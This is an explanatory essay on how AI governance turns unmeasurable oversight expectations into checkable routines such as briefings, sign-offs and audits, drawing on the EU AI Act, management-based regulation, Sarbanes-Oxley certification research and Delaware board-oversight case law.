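# Turning unmeasurable oversight expectations into observable routines in AI governance

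## Why regulators ask for routines when they cannot measure competence

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and institutions meant to limit the risks of artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on supervision. Directors supervise executives, safety officers supervise the release of new models, and trained staff monitor systems that sort job applicants or read medical scans. Legislators, courts and the public expect these people to supervise well. This is an oversight expectation, a demand for a quality, such as understanding or vigilance, that outsiders cannot measure directly.

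Regulators therefore tend to ask for routines, which they can observe. A routine is a practice that an organisation repeats on a schedule or at a set trigger, and that leaves a record others can check. In a regular briefing, those who run an activity report to those who must oversee it. An incident review is a structured inquiry after a failure or near miss. A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, which that person may later have to answer for. Finance and medicine have relied on such routines for decades, and they are now appearing in AI companies and AI laws. In all these settings, a routine may improve oversight, or people may carry it out without overseeing any better.

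### From an expectation to a routine

Nobody could enforce a bare expectation that the board of an AI company must understand the risks of its most capable models. An inspector cannot observe what a director understands, and a director's claim to understand is weak evidence. To make the expectation enforceable, someone first has to settle who briefs whom, how often and on what evidence, and then what the directors must decide, what goes on record and who may check the record.

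Suppose the head of safety briefs a risk committee of four directors. This is workable, but only those four board members get the briefing, and what they know about the models comes from one employee of the company they oversee. Walker and Fallon Smith, a company director and the founder of an AI firm, write that boards which learn about AI only from management updates "are not governing AI but observing it".

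A regulator can check whether a company held each of its four quarterly briefings, but the company could train and release a model between two of them. A careful rule-writer also requires briefings tied to specific events, such as one before every major release. Someone must then define "major", and a company that wants to avoid a briefing has a reason to call its release minor.

The largest loss probably comes in the evidence, where "the risks" become results from a list of tests, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Directors can also follow a chart of test scores without knowing what would make it misleading. Walker and Fallon Smith suggest that boards ask when a system's metrics last showed a problem and how the organisation found out, which is a good question because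 prepared slides seldom include the answer.

A briefing can end without a decision, so the rule should also require directors to vote on whether to release the model, delay it or attach conditions. But directors may vote the same way whether they understand the test results or simply trust the head of safety. The minutes record the date, attendance, papers and result, but they may well omit a question the head of safety could not answer, because a recorded worry can become evidence against the company if it proves right.

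Finally, a regulator or auditor gets the right to read the minutes, which show that the meeting took place. To learn more, the auditor needs a back-check, a second, independent observation of the same facts. The auditor could rerun one of the tests or interview a director without the head of safety in the room.

A demand for understanding has become a claim that four directors received certain papers on a certain day and voted. An outsider can verify all of this, but a board could do it while understanding nothing. The routine is still useful because directors who must vote have a reason to read the papers, a head of safety who must write a briefing has to find out what the tests showed, and nobody can claim afterwards that they weren't told.

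Rule-writers can choose how specific to make their requirements. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare broad principles with specific rules for developers of the most advanced AI. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles are more adaptable but harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, with regulators and third parties closely supervising companies, and adding rules as knowledge grows. This advice assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for those practices.

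### Why competence is hard to measure

Judging overseers by results instead of paperwork would take a regulator a long time, because serious failures are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company with good oversight has a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year, and a company with bad oversight has a 2% chance. After ten years, about 90% of the first kind and 82% of the second would have clean records. An accident would not prove that a company's oversight was bad either, because companies with good oversight have accidents too, though half as often. In AI, most of the evidence by then would concern models that nobody uses any more.

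Whether a weakness in a model leads to harm also depends partly on luck, such as whether an attacker finds it and whether somebody outside the company stops the attack. Two boards can therefore make the same decision on the same evidence and get opposite outcomes.

The other obvious method is to examine the overseers themselves. But an examiner has to know the right answers, and most of the people who know them for a company's newest models work for that company. Directors likewise know less than the company's engineers. It is easy to ask directors to rate their own knowledge, and Walker and Fallon Smith cite a Deloitte study in which 66% of board directors reported "limited to no knowledge" of AI. Their admission is fairly believable, but it is much harder to judge whether the other third know as much as they think.

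Some oversight is easier to test. A tool that ranks job applicants can make mistakes every week, and an examiner could plant some and count how many the person overseeing the tool catches. European law sets expectations for people in that role.

### Literacy and human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally obliged providers (those who develop AI systems) and deployers (those who use them) to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, but did not define "sufficient". In *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, the European Commission confirmed that companies had no duty to measure what employees know. It added that asking staff to read the instructions might not be enough. Companies needed no certificate and could keep an internal record of training, which turned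 an expectation about knowledge into a routine of running and recording courses.

Legislators then brought the law closer to practice. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but not to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to a recital in the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. National authorities are responsible for enforcement from August 2026.

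The amended duty requires roughly what an inspector could have checked anyway, so the change can be read as a retreat or as candour. Either way, a company whose staff learn nothing from their course can now comply. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, found no published evidence that any literacy programme does what Article 4 calls for. They offer three explanations. Corporate courses teach people to use AI productively, while the law concerns how systems fail and cause harm. Training companies can prosper without testing what people have learned. And researchers designed the existing literacy tests for students and the general public. Velasco and colleagues oppose certificates until there is a validated test, because certificates issued before then would only formalise box-ticking.

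The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring. Under *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The matching duty on deployers is almost purely an oversight expectation. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

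Neither duty applies yet, and the amending law has postponed the start dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and law enforcement, the start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Velasco and colleagues, the amendment did not change the high-risk obligations themselves.

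The delay leaves time to decide how to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to establish whether the overseer has been trained, has been warned about over-trusting the system and has a stop button. At the other, overseers monitor the system for a set period in an experiment, and researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override bad decisions correctly.

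The experiment comes much closer to measuring competence, but it requires specialists in human behaviour, its results may not carry over from one setting to another, and it may need repeating when the system is updated or staff change. Some duties also have no right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first and the experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", because an organisation can always justify its arrangements afterwards as the best available.

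### Management-based regulation

Regulators faced this problem long before AI, and their general answer was management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Technology-based rules govern how the firm acts, for example by requiring it to install a particular filter. Performance-based rules govern the firm's output, for example by limiting its emissions. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. They require the firm to plan, assess and document its own control of risk, but let it choose the technical measures.

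Food safety is a clear example. American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff" that is of little use against microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each firm lists what could go wrong at every stage of processing and picks the points where it can control those hazards. It sets a limit for each point, decides how and how often to check it, plans what to do when a reading falls outside the limit, and keeps records. The department does not approve the plan beforehand, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records. They can also take their own samples, which can reveal contamination even when a plant's paperwork is perfect.

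Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the approach suits industries where firms differ too much for one rule and regulators cannot easily monitor the results. It leaves decisions to the people who know most about the hazards, and managers may find their own rules more reasonable than the government's. Its weakness is that nobody can define "good management" precisely.

AI fits both conditions. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue for applying this approach to AI because systems vary too much and change too fast for a regulator to set fixed limits in advance, and because developers know more than regulators do. A ban on racial variables, for example, would not end a model's discrimination if postal codes give it much the same information. Coglianese and Crum would require firms to document what each system is for and how it could fail, test it adversarially, monitor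 it in use, and open their records to regulators or outside auditors.

One of Coglianese and Crum's examples shows how little an assigned human overseer may contribute. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not identify her. The driver assigned to take over had allegedly been watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more night-time testing. Perhaps it would have, but the human oversight already in the company's plan did not prevent the death.

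As evidence that the approach works, Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in American states with mandatory prevention planning, and fewer food-borne illnesses after the hazard-analysis rules. Most oversight routines lack such evidence of real outcomes. But researchers could count these outcomes, while severe AI accidents are so far too few to count in the same way. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, had already judged the benefits too unreliable to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese and Crum accept that without continuing supervision firms may "go through the motions" of planning.

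### How routines become hollow

A plan of that kind is a hollow routine, meaning that the organisation records it as done but it does not change what anyone knows, decides or fixes. Sociologists and economists have offered several explanations for why organisations produce hollow routines, and these explanations imply different remedies.

The oldest explanation does not assume bad faith. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, procedures and job titles because society expects a proper organisation to have them. This formal structure gives an organisation legitimacy, which helps it obtain money and survive, whether or not the structure helps the work. Since official procedures often fit the daily work badly, organisations let the two diverge, which is called decoupling. Decoupling lasts because everyone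 involved assumes the others are competent and avoids inspecting the work closely.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) makes the classic case for doubting that closer inspection would be enough. Power studied the spread of auditing through British public life and observed that auditors can rarely examine the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling quality. Organisations respond by adding documents and internal controls to make themselves auditable. An audit can then reassure people without giving them much knowledge. When a scandal breaks anyway, people usually call for more auditing.

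Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't follow it, as when a company promises quarterly briefings for its directors and skips them. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the policy, but the practice has little connection to its goal. The briefings take place every quarter, yet the directors understand no more than before. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to spread as outsiders demand more transparency, because monitoring makes a practice harder to skip but doesn't make it work. An inspector who compares the calendar with the minutes will find skipped briefings but won't find out whether the directors learned anything from the ones that took place.

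Economists reach a similar place by way of incentives. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple version, a safety officer spends effort *t*₁ on documentation and *t*₂ on looking for trouble, earns a reward of *a*₁ or *a*₂ for each unit, and bears a cost *C* that depends only on the total. The officer chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

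*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

Employees find an hour of either task equally burdensome, so they spend it on the task with the higher reward. If the employer can see only the documentation, the reward for the other task, *a*₂, is zero, and any positive reward for documentation, *a*₁, draws all the effort into paperwork. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when the unmeasured task is essential, an employer may do best to pay a flat wage and reward neither task, because most people will do some work without a bonus.

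The argument depends on writing briefings and looking for trouble competing for the same hours. If the officer cannot write an honest briefing without first looking for trouble, rewarding the briefing also rewards the search. Much of the skill in designing a routine lies in making the work the easiest way to produce the record.

### What a completed routine is worth as evidence

When a firm completes a routine, a regulator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much this changes the odds that the firm is competent. The regulator divides the share of competent firms that would complete the routine by the share of incompetent firms that would, then multiplies the prior odds by the result.

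Start with a firm that has a 50% chance of being competent, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose 95% of competent firms complete the routine and so do 90% of incompetent ones. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability rises from 50% to 51%. Now suppose the regulator has a test that 95% of competent firms pass and only 30% of incompetent ones. The ratio is about 3.2, and a pass raises the probability to 76%. Competent firms do equally well in both cases. The whole difference comes from how often incompetent firms succeed. (By the same arithmetic, the clean ten-year accident record described earlier would raise the estimate to about 53%.)

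| Evidence | Competent firms | Incompetent firms | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed routine | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Harder test | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |

In the last column, a missing record lowers the estimate to 33%, a much bigger change than a completed record produced. These routines are therefore better for detecting the worst firms than for identifying good ones. Repetition helps less than regulators might hope, because a firm that files its report in January will very likely file in February too, whether or not it is competent. Once the regulator rewards completion, more incompetent firms will complete the routine, which weakens the evidence further.

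A routine may make a firm safer as well as signal its competence to a regulator. Surgeons, for instance, use a safety checklist to change what happens in the operating theatre, whatever an inspector can learn from a completed one. If every firm completes a routine, regulators can't use it to tell which firms are competent, but it could still make every firm safer. Researchers can find out whether it does only by studying what happens after people adopt it.

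Any particular routine can be assessed with four questions. The first is whether people did it as the record states, which a back-check can settle. The second is whether it found anything. Organisations could easily track a useful measure of this, the finding rate, which is the share of occasions on which a routine reveals a problem or changes a decision. A rate near zero is ambiguous because there may have been nothing to find, but planting a known fault is one way to check whether the routine can detect problems. The third question is whether anything changed as a result, such as a delayed release or a repaired system. The fourth is whether outcomes improved, compared with similar organisations that had no such routine. The questions get harder to answer in that order, and a record of completion helps answer only the first.

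## Executive sign-offs under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Investors expect the executives of a listed company to know whether its accounts are true. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 turned that expectation into a set of sign-offs and tests. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide its debts, and its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told Congress that he was not an accountant. In June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted recording about $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Congress passed the Act the next month, partly to stop chief executives from pleading ignorance.

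Others have since copied the idea. A US privacy order requires Facebook's chief executive to certify compliance, and AI developers have begun assigning named people to approve their risk reports. Accounting is a good place to study sign-offs because companies that publish false accounts often have to correct them, so researchers can find out which accounts executives wrongly certified.

### What the law requires

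Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. Each certifies that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also send it. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious gaps in these controls and about any fraud by managers.

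Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so wilfully faces up to 20 years and $5 million. A prosecutor therefore has to prove what the executive knew, which outsiders could not observe in the first place.

Section 404 concerns the controls themselves. Under 404(a), management assesses them every year and publishes its conclusion. Under 404(b), the company's outside auditor also examines them and gives its own opinion, called an attestation. An auditor might take a sample of payments and look for evidence that a second person approved each one. The attestation is a check on management's assessment, although the company pays the auditor.

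| Section | Who acts | What goes on record | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | The accounts are fair to their knowledge, and they have evaluated the controls | Every annual and quarterly report |
| 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | The report is fair and complies with securities law, on pain of prison | Every report with financial statements |
| 404(a) | Management | Whether the controls over financial reporting work | Yearly |
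| 404(b) | Outside auditor | The auditor's own opinion on the controls | Yearly, at larger companies |

Management cannot call its controls effective if it knows of even one "material weakness", a flaw or combination of flaws that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts in time. Suppose one bookkeeper can add a new supplier to the system, approve its invoices and pay them. Even if the bookkeeper is honest and the accounts are correct, the company could still have a material weakness, because the term describes what could go wrong. A company can therefore report one before any harm has occurred.

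### How one signature produces many

The chief executive of a company with forty subsidiaries cannot check their ledgers personally, so executives usually ask the people below them to sign statements first. This practice is called sub-certification, and the Act does not require it. An accountant at a factory might certify that the stock in the warehouse matches the books. The division's controller then certifies that the figures from all its factories are complete and lists any exceptions. The finance chief collects these statements, and in many companies a committee of senior staff reviews the exceptions before the chief executive and finance chief sign.

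A chain like this gives people at each level a reason to ask questions and a way to pass bad news up. If the accounts turn out to be false, investigators can also trace where the false figure entered. But everyone in the chain relies on the person below. If the factory accountant signs without counting the stock, a dozen people can sign in good faith for stock that does not exist. The chain can even weaken the responsibility it was meant to create, because a chief executive who holds forty signed assurances has a good excuse for not knowing that the accounts were false.

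Sub-certification works worst against a fraud ordered from the top, because the people signing lower down answer to the person giving the orders. Companies don't normally publish how many exceptions it turns up, so outsiders can't calculate a finding rate or easily judge how well it works in other cases.

### What investors and juries made of the signature

In June 2002, shortly before Congress passed the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports, most of them by 14 August. The order created a natural test of whether these signatures gave investors new information. If they did, the shares of companies that certified should have risen, and the shares of those that failed to certify should have fallen. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik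 and Bruce Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, examined share prices, trading volume, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices, and found no significant reaction for either group.

Perhaps investors thought the signatures were worthless, or had already worked out which companies were in trouble. In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that banks' shares, by contrast, rose when their chief executives certified. Outsiders find a bank's accounts unusually hard to judge, so investors may have valued an executive's oath more there.

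For most companies, one would expect share prices to react only weakly to a signature. A chief executive who refuses to sign causes immediate alarm, so nearly all executives sign, honest or not, and a signature does little to distinguish them. But share prices can show only whether the signature informed investors, not whether having to sign made executives check their accounts more carefully.

HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals, provides some evidence on that point. The company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. According to the SEC's 2003 complaint, senior officers grew worried about the August 2002 certification and raised the scheme with Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive. Scrushy allegedly agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings but still certified the existing accounts. Weston Smith, the finance chief, also signed, but went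 to federal prosecutors in March 2003.

Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Act. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. The defence argued that they had run the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted Scrushy of every charge. Four years later a state judge in a civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible for the fraud and awarded shareholders about $2.9 billion.

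Three months before that acquittal, a New York jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers of fraud at WorldCom. Ebbers had resigned before the Act was passed, so he never certified anything under it. Two verdicts are too few to show how much a certification helps a prosecutor, but the signature clearly did not remove the need to prove knowledge. If the SEC's account is right, the signature's main effect at HealthSouth was to frighten the subordinates, who knew about the fraud and faced prison themselves. That was a benefit, but it came years after the fraud began.

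### Whether signing makes people more honest

The Act relies on fear of punishment. Another theory is that signing their name reminds people to be honest, and for some years this seemed to have strong support. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino and colleagues, 2012) argued that people should sign a form before filling it in, while they can still decide to be truthful.

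In one laboratory experiment by Shu and colleagues, participants solved puzzles for money and then reported their own scores on a form like a tax return. Of those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment, customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings, knowing that higher mileage could raise their premiums. Those who signed first appeared to have driven about 10% further, which the researchers took as a sign of greater honesty.

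All five original researchers later joined two others to test the idea again. In *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, Ariella Kristal and colleagues (2020) reported that the position of the signature made no difference across five new variations with 4,559 participants and a close repeat of the original laboratory experiment with 1,235. They also went back to the insurance data and noticed that the two groups of customers had very different mileages before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

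In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines the statistics of behavioural research, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. For instance, the reported distances were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 miles, whereas the distances real drivers cover cluster around typical values. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023 the blog also reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments. Dan Ariely, who had supplied the insurance data, and Gino, who had worked on the laboratory experiment, have both denied falsifying data.

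Regulators therefore have no good reason to expect that moving the signature line will make people more honest. These experiments mainly compared signing early with signing late, so they provide little evidence about whether signing helps at all when a false statement can lead to prison. Without the psychological theory, the argument for executive certification depends on legal consequences and on the checking executives do before they sign.

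### What the testing found

The evidence on testing is much richer, because the rules applied to some companies and not others. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used a cut-off in the rules as an experiment. US companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million could delay complying with section 404. A company with a float of $74 million is probably much like one with $76 million, so if a difference appears between them once only the larger one complies, the law is probably the cause. For foreign companies the cut-off was $700 million, and those below it could delay only the auditor's attestation.

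Compliance made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had intended. Managers were less inclined to present profits in the most flattering way. But compliance also imposed costs, and on balance it reduced the market value of small firms, whose investors seem to have thought the improvement in the accounts cost more than it was worth.

The result is strongest for companies near the cut-off in the first years of the law, when compliance was most expensive. Companies may also have deliberately stayed below the cut-off. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposed rule with a long review of the research, cites a study that found unusually many companies just under three such cut-offs, mainly because they had raised money through debt instead of shares. If cautious or badly run companies do this more than others,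 the companies on either side of a cut-off are less alike.

Auditors seem to find problems that managers miss or keep quiet about. In a 2011 study, SEC staff concluded that auditors' testing had generally brought out control deficiencies "that were not previously disclosed by management". At companies that need an attestation, managers and auditors now report ineffective controls at nearly identical rates, because each learns what the other has found before either report comes out. Readers can therefore no longer tell from the published reports whether an auditor changed management's mind or merely agreed with it, or how often auditors find problems that management had not disclosed.

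Many weaknesses still escape both of them. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that had later corrected their accounts and traced the original errors to weak controls, so every company in the sample had a weakness to report. Only about a third had reported one while the false figures stood, and the share fell over time. Hindsight makes this look worse than it was, since a flaw is easier to recognise after it has caused an error. But companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to report a weakness, so new investors tended to lack the warning when they most needed it.

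A company that uses the sign-off routine honestly and reports weak controls can end up worse off than one that signs and says nothing. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examines what happened after companies corrected their accounts. Those that had kept quiet about weak controls were no more likely to face penalties than those that had reported them, and lawsuits and the departure of managers were more common among the companies that had reported. A reported weakness is evidence that executives knew about a problem, which makes it harder for them to blame bad luck.

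### When a reported weakness changes nothing

Companies that need no attestation must still assess their controls every year under 404(a), and many report weak ones. According to the SEC, about 42% of companies in the smallest size class report at least one material weakness in a typical recent year, compared with about 16% in the middle class and 5% in the largest. Most companies in the two larger classes need an attestation and the smallest do not, but the difference in rates doesn't measure how much the auditors contribute. Large companies also have bigger finance departments, and a weakness that a company finds and repairs within the year may never appear in its report.

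By 2024, about a quarter of the smallest companies had reported ineffective controls for four years in a row. They made up more than two-thirds of the small companies reporting ineffective controls that year. Among the largest companies, only 0.4% had gone so long without a clean report. Some of the small companies may have fixed one weakness and found another, and a firm with three people in its accounts department cannot easily separate their duties. Even so, executives sign assessments that do find problems, yet in many companies the controls remain weak. This is close to a decoupling of the practice from its purpose. The assessments usefully warn investors, but the law does not oblige a company to fix the weaknesses it reports.

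In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated the costs and savings of exempting small companies from an auditor's check of their internal controls. Exempt firms saved an estimated $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But firms that wrongly reported effective controls, and so did not repair them, lost an estimated $719 million in future earnings. Their share prices also took longer to fall to a realistic level, a delay that Ge and colleagues valued at $935 million.

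The last two figures should not be added together. An overpriced share benefits the seller at the buyer's expense, so much of the $935 million moved from one investor to another. The lost earnings alone still exceed the savings. But the estimate of lost earnings depends on how accurately Ge and colleagues inferred which firms were hiding weaknesses, since no auditor had looked.

A more recent natural experiment suggests otherwise. In 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with annual revenue below $100 million from attestation. In her *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements*, Commissioner Allison Herren Lee objected that the change would increase risk and that the public had been given no chance to comment on some of the SEC's new analysis. A 2024 working paper by Jennifer McCallen and colleagues, which the SEC cites, compared the newly exempt companies with those that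 still needed an attestation. It found no significant difference in the weaknesses managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts.

At least two explanations could reconcile these findings. A company with little revenue has fewer sales to misstate, so an auditor may have less to find. And the companies exempted in 2020 had recently been through attestation, so their controls may have been in good order and may take years to decay. If the controls are decaying slowly, an early study would miss most of the harm.

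### Costs and benefits

Companies report a single total for audit fees, so researchers have to estimate the cost of attestation. A 2025 report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that audit fees at fewer than 100 companies that had lost their exemption rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change and then generally levelled off. The SEC lists lower estimates of the extra audit fees, such as about $73,000 a year for small firms in the study by Ge and colleagues. Audit fees don't cover work by a company's own staff and consultants. In 2019 the SEC estimated the total cost of attestation at $210,000 a year per company, while an earlier survey by its staff put the first-year total at $759,000.

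In 2024 less than 6% of exempt companies chose to buy an attestation, which suggests that most managers think it costs more than it is worth to them. But managers have a reason to avoid a test that might embarrass them, and they receive only part of the benefit, because other investors, lenders and rival companies also gain when accounts are reliable. One study in the SEC's review found that the cost of raising equity fell by about 1.5 percentage points for companies with known weaknesses around the time an auditor declared their controls sound. Those companies had also repaired their controls, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to the auditor's opinion.

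Attestation costs smaller companies more relative to their size. An extra $219,000 a year is about 0.3% of the public float of a company worth $75 million, but about 0.02% for a company worth $1 billion. A larger company's attestation would cost more, but even $1 million would be only 0.1%. The case for exempting very small companies, especially those with hardly any revenue, is therefore reasonable. It is much weaker for companies worth $1 billion, because attestation is relatively cheap for them and more investors depend on their accounts.

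### The rules in 2026

The exemptions from auditor attestation have grown steadily. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies, and in 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. After the 2020 change, the SEC proposed the largest exemption so far in May 2026. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion and at least five years of public reporting would still need an attestation. The SEC estimates that this would exempt 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that now need one.

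According to the SEC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), the companies in the top class would still account for 93.5% of total public float. The SEC hopes that lower costs will encourage more companies to list on the stock market. It also argues that the newly exempt firms are mostly well-established and that analysts, journalists and large investors watch them closely. But it concedes that their controls may be strong partly because auditors have been testing them.

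Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that about 81% of companies would go without attestation by default. Congress designed the relief for new companies as a temporary step towards full obligations, but the proposal would let many companies keep it indefinitely. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) also defends attestation, but the centre represents audit firms, which earn fees from the work. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by November 2026, when its officials were still meeting interested parties (SEC, *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*, 2026).

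Under the proposal, companies would lose the auditor's examination of their controls, which has the best evidence behind it, but keep the executives' certificates and management's own assessment, which have the least. This would save money, because testing is expensive and a signature costs almost nothing. But without an auditor examining the controls, a chief executive has less to rely on when signing and less reason to fear that someone will contradict the certificate.

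Executives may soon sign less often. Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) summarises a separate SEC proposal, dated 5 May 2026, that would let companies replace their quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one. Companies would choose once a year, could not switch midway, and would stay on quarterly reports if they made no choice, according to the law firm Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* (2026). Executives at companies that chose the new schedule would presumably certify two reports a year instead of four. Four professors at the Wharton business school argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC has overstated the benefits of this change and understated its harms.

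## Boards of directors: minutes, risk committees and regular briefings

Unlike the executives who certify a company's accounts, most directors of a large company have careers elsewhere. They meet perhaps eight times a year and learn nearly everything they know about the business from the managers they supervise. Shareholders still expect them to notice serious trouble and can sue when they miss it. Judges then have to decide what supervising well means. Delaware's judges matter most because about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated there, as are OpenAI and Anthropic.

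### Why judges ask about reporting systems

Delaware courts rarely consider whether a business decision was wise. If directors had no conflict of interest and decided in good faith by a rational process, the business judgment rule protects them even when the decision loses a lot of money. Chancellor William Allen defended this restraint in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). He thought judges and juries were poorly equipped to second-guess directors, and wrote that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other people.

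The rule helps less when the harm comes from something the directors never discussed, because there is no decision or process to examine. In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing by employees. Read broadly, the ruling gave the most legal protection to directors who knew very little.

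Allen rejected that reading. He reasoned that directors cannot supervise a company without timely information, and that federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 had raised the fines for corporate crime while rewarding companies that tried to prevent it. Directors therefore had to try in good faith to ensure that the company had a system for bringing them important information, though they could choose how detailed to make it. A court could then consider only whether directors had arranged to be informed, without judging their business decisions.

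Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid doctors for advice and research, and some of those doctors sent it patients. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of patients on public insurance. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf.

The board's records helped the directors. They included a guide, reviewed by lawyers most years, to contracts with doctors, as well as an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a 1993 report in which the outside auditors found no material weakness in the company's controls. Experts had also told the board that the contracts were lawful, though open to challenge. Allen wrote that only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show the bad faith needed for liability, and he saw essentially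 no evidence of such a failure.

The parties had already agreed to settle, and much of the settlement consisted of routines. Four directors would form a compliance committee, meet at least four times a year and report to the full board twice a year. The board would also discuss changes in health-care regulation every six months. Allen approved the deal but called its benefits "very modest", partly because the board already had a committee doing similar work.

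### A reporting system that failed and still protected the board

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later, in a case about AmSouth, an Alabama bank with about 600 branches. Two men had run a Ponzi scheme through accounts at a branch in Tennessee. At least one employee suspected something in 2000, but the bank did not file the prompt report that anti-money-laundering law requires. In 2004 it paid $50 million in fines and penalties.

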